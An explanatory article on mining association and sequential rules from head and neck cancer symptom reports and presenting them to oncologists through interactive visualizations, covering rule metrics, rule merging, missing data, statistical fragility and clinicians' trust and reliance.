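# Explaining rule-based clinical models to oncologists with interactive visual analytics, and what makes clinicians trust or reject the explanations

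## What does a rule-based cancer model say, and who has to understand it?

A rule-based clinical model is a set of short rules of the form "patients who have X also tend to have Y". A computer program extracts these rules from the records of earlier patients. In cancer care, the rules can link symptoms during treatment to symptoms many months later. Oncologists (cancer doctors) could use them to warn patients about likely later symptoms or to start preventive therapy early. To do this, oncologists need to read the rules correctly and find them credible, and some computer scientists build interactive displays to help with both.

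The fullest record of such displays comes from one collaboration on head and neck cancer between data scientists at the University of Illinois Chicago and the University of Iowa and radiation oncologists at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. *THALIS* (Floricel, Nipu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for exploring patients' symptom records. *DASS Good* (Wentzel, Floricel and colleagues, 2023) groups patients by the radiation dose to their organs. *Roses Have Thorns* (Floricel, Wentzel and colleagues, 2023) covers rules that link symptoms during treatment to symptoms after it.

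### Treatment and its after-effects

Head and neck cancer covers tumours of the mouth, throat, voice box, salivary glands and nasal cavity. *Toxicities in long‐term survivors of head and neck cancer* (Taylor, Amdal and colleagues, 2025) cites about 946,000 new diagnoses in 2022. Surgery or radiotherapy alone can treat an early tumour. Advanced disease usually needs radiotherapy with chemotherapy, or surgery followed by radiotherapy. Chemotherapy is called "induction" when it comes before radiation and "concurrent" when it is given during the same weeks. Of the 823 MD Anderson patients in *Roses Have Thorns*, 329 had concurrent chemotherapy with radiation, 199 had radiation alone, and 163 had induction chemotherapy first. The other 132 had surgery, alone or with other treatments.

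*Long‐Term Patient‐Reported Outcomes and Dosimetric Predictors of Quality of Life* (Lawless, Jayamanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sydney hospital where the standard full course of radiotherapy was 70 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) in 35 sessions over seven weeks. Practice is also shifting. *Perioperative immune checkpoint inhibition in head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*, a 2026 review, reports that immunotherapy around the time of surgery lengthened the time patients lived without a relapse or similar setback, but that adding it to curative chemoradiation did not help. The treatment groups in *Roses Have Thorns* don't include a separate one for immunotherapy, so it's unclear how well rules from those records would apply to patients who receive it.

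Many of these patients now live for a long time. Wentzel and colleagues attribute the improvement in survival to a shift from tumours caused by smoking to less aggressive ones caused by the human papillomavirus (HPV). In the Sydney group, which had cancer of the middle throat, 90% of patients whose tumours carried p16, a marker of HPV, were alive after five years, against 52% of those whose tumours did not. Five-year survival still varies by cancer site, from about 90% for lip cancer to about 25% for cancer of the lower throat.

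Taylor and colleagues had clinicians examine 1,094 survivors at least five years after diagnosis, and 68% had at least one moderate or severe lasting side effect. Dry mouth was the most common problem, affecting 67%, though most cases were mild. It was also the worst-scoring problem among survivors in Sydney, although 93% of them did not regret their radiotherapy. Lawless and colleagues found that each additional 10 gray to the salivary gland on the opposite side from the tumour was associated with a dry-mouth score about 10 points worse on a 100-point scale.

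Preventive treatment exists for some of these effects, but it is itself a burden, so oncologists want to know who is at high risk. The MD Anderson oncologists also wanted predictions because their patients kept skipping swallowing exercises and pain medication. The doctors thought that a predicted course of symptoms, based on similar patients, might persuade patients to keep up with both.

Such predictions are based on a questionnaire, the MD Anderson Symptom Inventory. Its head and neck version has 28 items. Thirteen are symptoms common to all cancers, such as fatigue, nausea and dry mouth. Nine are specific to the head and neck, such as trouble with tasting or swallowing, and six measure how much symptoms interfere with things like work, mood and walking. *Japanese version of the MD Anderson Symptom Inventory for Head and Neck* explains that patients rate each item at its worst over the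 past 24 hours, from 0 (absent) to 10 (as bad as they can imagine).

In *Roses Have Thorns*, patients rated their symptoms once before treatment, weekly for seven weeks during it, and then only at 6 weeks and at 6, 12 and 18 months afterwards. Each patient gave up to 336 ratings, two thirds of them before or during treatment. Researchers call symptoms during treatment acute and symptoms after it late. Clinicians understand late symptoms least, but the schedule collects fewer ratings of them, a limitation for modelling that Floricel and colleagues acknowledge. The schedule follows patients' appointments, which after treatment are mainly to check whether the cancer has returned.

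### What a rule contains

An association rule, written X → Y, is a statement mined from data that patients who have X tend also to have Y. X is the antecedent and Y the consequent, and either may contain several symptoms. The usual illustration is a supermarket where customers who buy one product also buy another. A sequential rule adds the condition that X comes before Y in time. The example in *Roses Have Thorns* is {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth}: patients who have trouble with taste and nausea during treatment are more likely to have a dry mouth after it. (A rule only deals in present and absent, so the modellers first apply a cut-off to the 0-to-10 ratings.)

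Three numbers describe each rule.

$$\text{support}(X \to Y) = \frac{\text{patients with both } X \text{ and } Y}{\text{all patients}}$$

$$\text{confidence}(X \to Y) = \frac{\text{patients with both } X \text{ and } Y}{\text{patients with } X}$$

$$\text{lift}(X \to Y) = \frac{\text{confidence}(X \to Y)}{\text{share of all patients with } Y}$$

Support is how common the whole pattern is. Confidence is the risk of Y for a patient who already has X. Lift is that risk divided by the risk in the whole group. If X and Y were unrelated, patients with X would get Y as often as everybody else, and lift would be 1.

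In an invented group of 100 patients, 40 have both taste loss and nausea during treatment, 50 have dry mouth later, and 30 have all three. Support is 30/100 = 0.30, confidence is 30/40 = 0.75, and lift is 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. If 75 of the 100 had late dry mouth and nothing else changed, lift would fall to 0.75/0.75 = 1.

| | 50 patients have late dry mouth | 75 patients have late dry mouth |
|---|---|---|
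| Support | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Dry mouth among the 60 patients without the antecedent | 20 of 60 (33%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Lift | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the second group the rule doesn't help predict dry mouth, because the risk is 75% whether or not a patient has taste loss and nausea. An oncologist who looked only at the confidence would see the same 75% in both groups. This is why Floricel and colleagues kept only rules with a lift above 1.

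Lift can never exceed 1 divided by the share of patients who have Y, so for a symptom that three quarters of patients get, the maximum is 1.33 however good the rule is. Dry mouth is nearly that common, so a modest lift for it may be close to the maximum. Lift is also the same in both directions. Swapping X and Y in the first group leaves lift at 1.5 but lowers confidence to 30/50 = 0.60. The order in a sequential rule comes from when X and Y occurred, not from these calculations.

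The meaning of a rule's support also depends on what the program counts. *Roses Have Thorns* counts patients, so a support of 0.30 means 30% of patients. *THALIS* counts completed questionnaires, so one patient with a persistent pair of symptoms can contribute to the same rule many times.

### Groups of patients, and linked views

The rules describe symptoms, whereas clustering sorts patients into groups called patient clusters. The program treats each patient as a list of numbers, measures how far apart any two lists are, and puts patients with similar lists together, without using predefined groups. In *THALIS*, the numbers were the 28 symptom ratings at a chosen time, and the result was one group with a high symptom burden and another with a low one. The clinicians preferred two groups because two were easier to compare. In *DASS Good*, the numbers were radiation doses to selected organs,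 and the groups stood in for high and low risk of a late symptom.

Clinicians also use the term "symptom cluster" for symptoms that occur together. *Symptom Clusters and Related Factors of Late Toxicities*, a 2026 survey of 83 survivors, describes one cluster of dry mouth and sticky saliva and another that includes mouth sores, taste changes and hoarseness. A patient can score high on both, whereas in *THALIS* each patient belongs to one group or the other.

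Visual analytics presents such computed results in several linked, interactive pictures. In the *Roses Have Thorns* system, one panel shows which acute symptoms predict which late ones, another shows every patient as a dot, and a third shows individual patients' ratings over time. When the user selects a few unusual dots, the timelines show only those patients. During one session, the evaluators selected a patient far from the rest, checked the record and found that the ratings from the treatment period were missing. They could not have traced the pattern back to that patient from a printed list of rules.

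### Why readable rules still need explaining

Rule mining has a reputation for transparency because anyone can read a rule like {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth}. But 28 symptoms make 378 pairs, and each pair could precede any of 28 late symptoms, which gives 10,584 possible rules of this form. Using strict thresholds, Floricel and colleagues reduced the number to between 9 and 46 rules per treatment group. Many of the remaining rules differed by only a symptom or two and were based on nearly the same patients. A reader who sees ten such rules may take them for ten separate findings, when they are closer to one. The team therefore merged similar rules into summaries, called rule clusters, before visualizing them.

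The harder problem is that these relationships may not be causal. Taste loss and dry mouth may occur together because the same radiation damaged the tongue and the salivary glands, in which case treating the taste loss would not relieve the dry mouth. *THALIS* warns that its relationships "are not necessarily causal", but even specialists can forget this. *Roses Have Thorns* reports that, for patients who had induction and then concurrent chemotherapy, the model predicted an almost doubled likelihood that appetite and skin problems "could cause" dry mouth. The figure behind that sentence compares how often the whole pattern occurs under this treatment and under the others, which provides no evidence about causes. If the people who built the system can make this mistake, a busy clinician seeing it for the first time surely can too.

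### Three kinds of reader

How much explanation a model needs depends on who is looking at it. Model builders, the data scientists who develop the model, have to choose its thresholds and catch its errors. The *Roses Have Thorns* system was designed for them first, and one senior model builder mostly wanted to find the rules with the highest confidence and support.

A co-developing clinician is an oncologist who helped shape the model or its interface. The ones in this collaboration used the same screen to answer different questions. They looked for biological mechanisms behind the patterns, compared treatments side by side, and wanted to examine individual patients who did not fit. Often they did not operate the tool themselves. In *DASS Good*, the model builders operated it while clinicians commented, and in the *Roses Have Thorns* case studies, the first author operated it at the evaluators'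 direction.

Outside clinicians use a finished model that they did not help build. The nearest example from the same collaboration is a public risk calculator for head and neck cancer, which uses survival statistics instead of rules. Nipu, van Dijk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Lessons from the Development and Deployment of an Interactive Oncological Risk Estimator*. They designed it for clinicians in many centres and countries who, in the team's experience, generally have little practice reading data graphics. These clinicians start with the patient in front of them and have no weekly meetings where they could learn what the glyphs mean.

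Co-developers can like features that other people don't find useful. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) recall a treatment model whose interface included a gallery of the most similar earlier patients. The gallery was a favourite of the people who had helped build the system, but broader audiences "neither used it nor saw its value". This is one team's recollection, without counts, but it is a good reason to be careful with praise from co-developers, because most of these systems have been shown to them rather than to outsiders.

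### Trust and reliance

Praise is also different from use. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that researchers still build on, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They wrote that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In practice, trust is usually a questionnaire score, while reliance is whether the person follows the model's advice.

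Trust influences whether clinicians rely on a model, but it doesn't fully determine it. An oncologist may think highly of a model but have no time to open it, or may doubt it but follow it because nothing better is available. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with actually following its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

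More reliance isn't automatically better either, because models are sometimes wrong. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found three main methods. Ten experiments checked whether the final decision was right. Two checked whether the model's influence had changed people's decisions for the better or for the worse. The other ten used a stricter test, which asks people for their own judgement first and then, when the model disagrees, checks whether they switch if it is right and keep their answer if it is wrong.

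The stricter test is more informative because a doctor who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten. That doctor will score well on final decisions without having caught any of the model's errors.

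## How are symptom reports turned into a few readable rules?

To catch a model's errors, clinicians need to know where those errors can arise. Many errors in mined rules arise before anyone sees a rule, when the modellers decide what counts as having a symptom, how common a pattern must be, and which rules to merge.

### From factor analysis to rules

The MD Anderson oncologists originally studied groups of symptoms with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores. Published groupings came from cohorts of 80 to 270 patients, and the oncologists hoped to reproduce them with the 699 patients in *THALIS*. Over several sessions, the team found that it could not reproduce the earlier groupings in the larger cohort, and it moved to association rules.

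Each completed questionnaire served as a transaction, the data-mining term for a unit such as a shopper's basket. Floricel and colleagues illustrate this with three questionnaires. The first lists fatigue and drowsiness, the second pain and drowsiness, and the third fatigue, pain and trouble swallowing. Fatigue and drowsiness each appear in two of the three questionnaires but appear together in only one, so the rule {fatigue} → {drowsiness} has a support of 1/3. Its lift is (1/3) / (2/3 × 2/3) = 0.75, so a filter that keeps only rules with lift above 1 would discard it.

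Real questionnaires have 28 items, which allow more than 268 million combinations. The Apriori algorithm avoids checking them all by first counting single symptoms and dropping those below the minimum support. It then builds pairs only from the remaining symptoms, triples only from the remaining pairs, and so on. This misses no frequent combinations, because a combination can never be more common than its rarest member. Finally, the algorithm divides each frequent combination into an antecedent and a consequent and calculates the rule's scores.

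The team ran Apriori once on questionnaires from the treatment period and once on later ones, so each rule links symptoms within one period and none predicts a late symptom from an acute one. The display showed the top 20 rules for each period, a number the team chose by trial because only a few rules interested the clinicians.

A companion paper lists some of the rules themselves. Biggs, Floricel and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Symptom Clusters Through Association Rule Mining*, set the minimum support at 20% and split every symptom into two items, "low" for ratings below 5 and "severe" for 5 or more. These five rules had the highest lift during treatment:

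| Antecedent | Consequent | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe pain, severe taste problems | severe mouth sores | 0.85 | 2.82 |
| severe mucus, severe taste problems | severe swallowing problems | 0.77 | 2.71 |
| severe swallowing problems, severe taste problems | severe mucus | 0.89 | 2.70 |
| severe mucus, severe taste problems | severe dry mouth | 0.75 | 2.64 |
| low drowsiness | low fatigue | 0.76 | 2.19 |

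Dividing confidence by lift gives the share of all patients who have the consequent. For the first rule, that is 0.85/2.82, or 30%, so severe mouth sores were almost three times as common among patients with severe pain and taste problems as in the whole group. The association is strong, but oncologists already know that mouth sores cause pain. The second and third rules arrange the same three symptoms differently, so the same patients support both.

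### Adding time

To predict late symptoms, *Roses Have Thorns* groups the data by patient instead of by questionnaire, so that each record covers both treatment and its aftermath. The program makes two lists for each patient. The acute list contains every symptom the patient rated 5 or higher at least once before or during treatment. The late list contains every symptom rated 3 or higher at least once afterwards. The late cut-off is lower because late ratings are generally lower.

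These lists discard much of the detail in patients' ratings. A patient who rated taste problems at 5 in a single week and dry mouth at 3 at one later visit gets the same two lists as a patient who rated both at 10 throughout. The acute list also includes the questionnaire from before treatment, so pain a patient already had counts the same as pain from radiation.

The modellers then divided the patients by treatment and ran a sequential rule-mining algorithm called CMDeo on each group. They left out the 57 patients who had surgery alone, who had given no weekly ratings. CMDeo takes antecedents from the acute lists and consequents from the late lists, and keeps the rules that meet set thresholds. Floricel and colleagues required a support of at least 30% or 40% (depending on group size), a confidence of at least 50%, and a lift above 1.

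The support threshold limits which symptoms the model can predict. A rule cannot be more common than any symptom it predicts, so a late symptom that affects fewer than 30% of a treatment group can never appear as a prediction, however serious it is. This is probably one reason the final summaries usually predicted only one or two late symptoms, mainly dry mouth and taste problems.

### Merging similar rules

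Within each treatment, the patients behind the remaining 9 to 46 rules overlapped by more than 90%. To merge the rules, the team first measured how similar two rules were with the Jaccard index. If A is the set of patients who support one rule and B the set who support the other, then

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two rules have 10 supporting patients each and share 9 of them, there are 11 different patients in total, and the similarity is 9/11 ≈ 0.82.

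The program then groups the rules by complete-linkage clustering. Each rule starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly joins the two most similar clusters. It measures the similarity of two clusters by their least similar pair of rules, one from each cluster. Suppose rules 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.82, rules 2 and 3 have 0.80, and rules 1 and 3 have 0.50. The program joins rules 1 and 2 first. Rule 3 then has a similarity of 0.50 to the new cluster, so it probably stays out even though it is close to rule 2. The team chose this method to keep odd rules out of the clusters, and the method also let them adjust clusters by hand. They decided how many clusters to keep after inspecting the results for all treatments.

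Finally, the program combines all the antecedents and all the consequents in a cluster into one rule. For example, {taste} → {dry mouth} and {nausea} → {dry mouth} become {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth}. The combined rule looks like an ordinary rule, but the algorithm may never have mined it, and its confidence can differ from that of either original. The table shows two invented groups of 100 patients.

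| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {taste} → {dry mouth} | 45 of 60 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| {nausea} → {dry mouth} | 45 of 60 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Patients who support both rules | 40 | 40 |
| Jaccard similarity | 40/50 = 0.80 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Patients with both acute symptoms but no late dry mouth | 15 | 0 |
| {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth} | 40 of 55 (73%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

Having both symptoms is no worse than having one in the first group, but it makes late dry mouth certain in the second. The merging step can't distinguish the groups because Jaccard similarity counts only patients who had both a rule's antecedent and its consequent, and ignores those who had the antecedent alone. A merged rule can also fall below the original thresholds. If two rules each have 32% support and 29% of all patients satisfy both, their similarity is 29/35 = 0.83, but the combined rule has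 only 29% support, below the 30% minimum.

The summaries are also ambiguous between "and" and "or". The system attaches to each cluster every patient who supports any of its rules, but someone reading {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth} will naturally think of patients with both symptoms. In the invented groups, the first interpretation gives 50 patients and the second gives 40. Pooling consequents adds to the confusion, since {appetite} → {taste} and {skin} → {dry mouth} would merge into a summary that appears to link each acute symptom with each late one. Something like this may have happened in the paper itself, where the cluster of appetite and skin problems predicts late taste problems in one case study and dry mouth in the other.

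The "almost doubled likelihood" that the paper reports for induction followed by concurrent chemotherapy is a ratio of 1.88. It is the cluster's support under that treatment divided by its support under all the others, where support is the share of patients with the antecedent multiplied by the confidence. If 60% of patients had the acute symptoms under this treatment and 32% under the others, and 70% of those patients in each group went on to the late symptom, the ratio would be 1.88. The treatment would have produced more acute symptoms, but patients who had them would be no more likely to develop the late symptom.

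Other teams handle overlapping rules without creating new ones. *Combined clustering and association-rule analysis for hospital costs and length of stay*, a 2026 study of brain haemorrhage, groups related rules into families and leaves each rule unchanged. A more conservative kind of pruning drops a longer rule when its extra items change neither support nor confidence. Both approaches leave more rules on the screen than merging does, but every rule shown has a calculated confidence. Merging seems defensible for organizing a display if the system recalculates the scores for the combined rule and lets the reader open the cluster to see the original rules.

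### Missing answers

*THALIS* gives two different accounts of how it handled missing ratings. According to its data section, the team filled each gap with the patient's previous rating. According to its rule-mining section, the team left the gap unfilled and omitted the symptom from that questionnaire's list. Biggs and colleagues replaced missing scores with 0, as did *Roses Have Thorns*, which adds that the models did not consider these zeros. A zero and an omission usually have the same effect in rule mining. If the patient remains in the total, the program treats the patient as not having the symptom.

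Missing follow-up ratings can lower a rule's confidence. If 50 patients have taste loss and 40 of them develop a dry mouth, the true confidence is 80%. If 10 of the 50 have not yet returned for follow-up, and 8 of those have a dry mouth, the program finds only the other 32 cases among the 50 patients, or 64%. Floricel and colleagues acknowledge that some patients were still under observation and lacked many late ratings, and that this affected the predictions.

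Missing answers can also create an association where none exists. Suppose 80 patients answer every question, and 40 have an acute symptom, 40 have a late one and 20 have both. The symptoms are unrelated, so lift is 1. If we add 20 patients who never answer and score them as zeros, support becomes 20/100, each symptom's share becomes 40/100, and lift rises to 0.20 / (0.40 × 0.40) = 1.25. Few real patients skip everything, and Biggs and colleagues excluded those without any questionnaire in the period under study. But in *Roses Have Thorns* one high rating at any visit is enough to enter a list, so patients who answer more often have more chances to enter both. *THALIS* reports completion rates of 60% to 90% for questionnaires in head and neck trials, so enough answers may be missing for this effect to be substantial.

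### Small groups and many candidates

Splitting patients by treatment makes clinical sense but produces small groups. Only 97 patients had induction followed by concurrent chemotherapy, and 66 had induction followed by radiation alone. A support of 30% means about 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Both treatment groups are about the size of the smallest cohorts whose symptom groupings had failed to carry over to *THALIS*.

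A rule in the group of 66 could pass every filter with 40 patients who have the antecedent, 20 of whom develop the late symptom. Its confidence is 50%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%. If 12 of the other 26 patients also develop the symptom, their risk is 46%, and lift is 1.03. The standard check for such a small difference is Fisher's exact test. With N patients, a who have the antecedent, c who have the consequent and k who have both, it gives the probability that chance alone would produce at least k joint cases:

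$$p = \sum_{j \ge k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\,\binom{N-c}{a-j}}{\binom{N}{a}}$$

Here p is about 0.48, so unrelated symptoms would show an association at least this strong nearly half the time. Lift alone doesn't show this. *The Association Between Dexmedetomidine and Bradycardia*, a 2025 drug-safety study, notes that the standard lift measure comes without a confidence interval or a p-value, and that a high lift can result from sampling variability.

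The problem grows with the number of candidate rules. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, found that standard methods turn up many spurious patterns even in random data. When two symptoms are unrelated, their lift in a sample is above 1 about half the time, so requiring a lift above 1 removes only about half of the rules that link unrelated symptoms. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the rules that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is no more than (i/m) × α, and keeps every rule up to that rank. With 78 candidates and α = 0.10, the threshold is 0.0013 for the smallest p-value and 0.009 for the seventh smallest. *Roses Have Thorns* reports no such test.

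A minimum support of 30% removes the rare coincidences that cause most trouble elsewhere, and chance is a smaller worry in the larger treatment groups of 199 and 329 patients. A more likely weakness in those groups is that people who feel ill tend to rate many symptoms highly, both during and after treatment. Nearly every acute symptom would then appear to predict nearly every late one, with a lift above 1. Such rules would pass a significance test but tell an oncologist little more than that patients who suffer more during treatment also suffer more later. There is a hint of this in the case studies, where patients with a moderate or high overall burden usually belonged to both clusters.

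### How much the cut-offs matter

There are clinical reasons for the cut-offs of 5 and 3, but others would be just as reasonable. *Long-term patient reported outcomes following radiation therapy for oropharyngeal cancer* (Eraj, Jomaa and colleagues, 2017), which used the same questionnaire at MD Anderson, treated ratings of 1 to 4 as mild, 5 and 6 as moderate, and 7 or more as severe. The acute cut-off of 5 matches the start of the moderate band, while the late cut-off of 3 falls in the middle of the mild one. A patient told to expect a dry mouth because of a late-stage rule may therefore have only mild symptoms. *Roses Have Thorns* also gives two definitions of the late stage, one starting 6 weeks after treatment and the other 6 months after. Symptoms usually ease after treatment ends, so including the 6-week visit could count lingering acute symptoms as late ones.

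One senior model builder praised the interface for letting users compare thresholds, but the paper doesn't report how the rules changed when the thresholds did. The clearest recent evidence on this comes from fertility medicine. *Exploring Co-Occurring Clinical and Treatment Characteristics Associated with In Vitro Fertilization Failure* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mined the records of 733 women with polycystic ovary syndrome for combinations of characteristics that went with failure to become pregnant. It used the same confidence and lift filters as *Roses Have Thorns*, with a minimum support of 5%. Of 78 candidate combinations of patient characteristics, 38 passed the filters, 32 remained after pruning, and only 7 survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%.

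Small changes to the thresholds changed the rules. Raising the minimum confidence from 50% to 60% cut the 7 rules to 3. One of the 7, which combined age over 35, a body mass index of at least 24 and pelvic adhesions (scar tissue), disappeared when the age cut-off moved to 38. No rules remained at a cut-off of 40. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the rules should not be used to guide treatment.

They also ran a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant. Age had a small association with failure, while body mass index and pelvic adhesions had no detectable association. So two of the three items in the rule may have contributed nothing to failure. The same could be true of nausea in {taste, nausea} → {dry mouth}, and the rule's support, confidence and lift would not reveal it. The *Roses Have Thorns* rules need far more support, so they should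 be less fragile than these, but nobody has published a comparison that tests this.

### Checking rules before showing them

The simplest safeguard is to test rules on data that were not used to mine them. *DiSARM* (Liu and Kashima, 2026) does this with retail purchases. It mines rules from 70% of the data and tests each one on a further 10%, keeping it only if lift is still above 1 and the rule passes Fisher's test after correction. The last 20% is used for a final evaluation. Rules chosen for high lift or similar statistical scores held up well, with at least 92% passing the final check on average. Without the intermediate test, many of the rules that a language model had picked out as surprising failed, especially in the smaller datasets, the smallest of which had 7,501 transactions. This is a concern for symptom research, where surprising rules excite clinicians most and cohorts are about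 a tenth the size of that smallest dataset.

Holding back data is hardly practical with 66 patients, since 20% of them is 13 people. Resampling suits small groups better. The program draws many new samples from the existing patients, with repeats allowed, mines each sample for rules and counts how often each rule recurs. Rahemi and Omidi (2026), in *Deterministic Overlapping Multimorbidity Phenotypes for Leakage-Safe EHR Modeling of Incident Cognitive Impairment*, accepted a pattern of chronic diseases only if it recurred in at least 70% of such samples. They used the stable patterns to help define three fixed patient categories for 23,435 older adults. Adding these categories to a model of later cognitive impairment barely improved its predictions, so a stable pattern may not be much use for prediction.

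For *THALIS*, any such check would have to sample or split the data by patient. Questionnaires from one person resemble each other, so if some are in the mining data and others in the test data, a rule can look confirmed because the same patient appears in both. *Analysis of pediatric absence epilepsy electroencephalograms using a mining-based association rule approach*, a 2026 study with several recordings per child, splits its data by patient for this reason.

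The head and neck collaboration has since found that adding symptom-burden clusters, based on predicted symptom ratings, improved forecasts of radiation side effects and survival (Anyimadu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *PRO-Based Stratification Improves Model Prediction for Toxicity and Survival*). The sequential rules still lack an equivalent test. A resampling study of *Roses Have Thorns* would need no new patients, but it would have to repeat the merging as well as the mining, because oncologists see the merged summaries.

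## Which drawings of rules can people read?

After mining and merging the rules, modellers can present them as sentences, a table, a tree or a network. In controlled experiments, this choice had a large effect on how quickly people found an answer but little effect on whether they got it right. Most participants, however, were online workers or students. The evidence on oncologists consists mainly of comments that a few of them made while helping to develop two successive designs.

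### Lists, tables and trees

A text list needs no training and works well for checking one rule at a time. Comparing rules is slower because the same symptom can appear at a different place in each line. In the judgement of Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, lists become "surprisingly daunting to interpret" beyond about ten rules, though they did not measure this. The head and neck team's senior model builders also found sequential rules hard to interpret when the team first showed them as a list.

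A matrix makes searching easier by giving each rule a row and each symptom a column. Here are four of the rules that Biggs and colleagues mined from the treatment period, with a dot for each severe symptom in the antecedent:

| Taste | Mucus | Swallowing | Pain | Consequent (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ● | | | ● | mouth sores |
| ● | ● | | | swallowing problems |
| ● | | ● | | mucus |
| ● | ● | | | dry mouth |

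The first column is filled in every row, so readers can see at once that every antecedent includes taste problems. They can also see that the second and fourth rows have the same antecedent, which is easy to miss in a list. However, a matrix takes up a lot of space because it needs a column for each of the 28 symptoms, and a rule with two or three symptoms leaves most of them empty.

Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) built *RuleMatrix*, an interactive matrix that can hold more than 100 rules and 30 features (the characteristics the rules refer to). They consider its readability validated only below 60 rules and 20 features, and their user study used 20 rules. For larger rule sets, *RuleExplorer* (2024) puts only representative rules in the matrix and adds a bottom row showing how many of them use each feature.

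A decision tree has one question at each branch, and each path from the root to a tip is a rule. This suits a doctor considering one patient, who can answer the questions in turn to reach a single prediction. Symptom rules mined from data don't fit a tree well, because they have no common first question and one patient can match several of them. Trees also grow quickly, and Ming and colleagues doubt that anyone would find a tree with over 100 nodes easy to understand. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) combines the two forms in a "feature-aligned tree". The 24 volunteers in its study completed fairly complex tasks with very high accuracy.

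Experiments comparing these forms have disagreed about which is best. In the studies that Yuan and colleagues summarize, trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies, and structured text worked better than both for finding the conditions that matched an action. Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and lists, and found that tables worked best. The best form probably depends on the question the reader is trying to answer.

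Rules can also be drawn on parallel axes. Each position in a rule gets a vertical axis, and each rule is a line across the axes to its consequent. Lines that end at the same symptom converge, which makes the rules' direction clear. But similar rules follow nearly the same path and hide one another. The line also has to reach either taste or nausea first, even though the antecedent {taste, nausea} is unordered. The reading experiments described below didn't include this form, so its limit is unknown. It would probably work poorly for the overlapping rules in *Roses Have Thorns*.

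Some clinical systems combine several forms. In *Visualizing Rule-based Classifiers for Clinical Risk Prognosis*, Antweiler and Fuchs (2022) worked with hospital doctors on rules that predict which inpatients will deteriorate, based on diagnosis and procedure codes in German hospital records. The main view of their prototype is a list of rules with quality scores, next to a tree of the codes and a view of how code combinations are spread across the rules the user selects. Doctors can use it to look for similar or contradictory rules and change them. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) also examines the logic of rule sets, and one of its two case studies is a COVID-19 prediction model.

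### The THALIS network

The head and neck team began with a node-link diagram. *THALIS* draws each symptom as a rectangle and each of its top 20 rules as a circle. Arrows run from the antecedent symptoms to the circle, and from the circle to the consequent. For {pain, taste} → {mouth sores}, two arrows enter the circle and one leaves. A larger circle means higher support, and a darker one means higher lift. Clicking a rule highlights its symptoms, and clicking a symptom highlights every rule that contains it. Filters fade out rules with low support or lift.

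Neither size nor shade represents confidence, so the diagram leaves out the risk for a patient who already has the antecedent, which is what a patient would usually ask about.

The clinicians chose the network because they thought broader audiences would find it friendlier than the alternatives, and because there were few symptoms and rules to draw. The network also made it easy to see which symptoms connect several rules. One oncologist said that the group had already established the link between taste problems and dry mouth after treatment, but "we haven't thought of the taste to sores link" during treatment. Another wanted to show patients the diagram to explain that pain, swallowing trouble and fatigue go together. This oncologist added that the team did not know whether one symptom caused another, so at least one clinician did not read the arrows as causal.

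The layout is easier to misread. The team rejected three layout algorithms, one that produced a tree-like drawing and two that produced clutter. The one it kept places symptoms with many connections near the centre. In the case study, the oncologists were surprised to see mucus at the centre of the network for the treatment period. But a symptom can end up there because the program has mined several versions of the same pattern. For example, *THALIS* would draw the second and third rows of the matrix above as two circles, and both would add connections to mucus. A central position therefore doesn't mean that a symptom is medically important, or even that it affects many patients.

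Floricel and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that networks suit sets of fewer than 100 rules, but their next project, *Roses Have Thorns*, suggests a lower limit. Its early prototypes combined networks with bar charts and had so many arrows that they were cluttered. The paper doesn't give the number of rules in those prototypes, but even the largest filtered set had only 46. If each rule has three symptoms, 20 rules need 60 arrows and 46 need 138, all between the same few rectangles.

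Showing time in a network was also difficult. In *THALIS*, each network covers one period, so a single rectangle for dry mouth is enough. A sequential rule can have dry mouth during treatment as its antecedent and dry mouth after treatment as its consequent. A network then needs two rectangles for the same symptom, or one rectangle with two meanings. Floricel and colleagues found that their network prototypes did not capture temporal order well, and they stopped drawing individual rules altogether.

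### Roses and outlines

*Roses Have Thorns* replaces the rectangle with a rose glyph, a small round chart of one symptom's course over time, based on Florence Nightingale's rose diagram. Each glyph has twelve petals, one for each time point, running clockwise from nine o'clock. A petal's length shows the symptom's average rating in the chosen group of patients. Eight pink petals cover the ratings before and during treatment, and four wider purple petals cover those after it.

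The main panel has acute symptoms on the left and late symptoms on the right. A coloured outline surrounds the symptoms of each rule cluster, so a reader can follow one colour from the acute symptoms to the late ones they predict. A legend lists the symptoms in each cluster and gives three numbers: how common the acute symptoms are, the risk of the late ones, and how the cluster's support compares with its support under other treatments. Faint roses at the right edge mark late symptoms that appeared in mined rules but failed the filters. They remind the reader that a late symptom can be common even when the model can't predict it.

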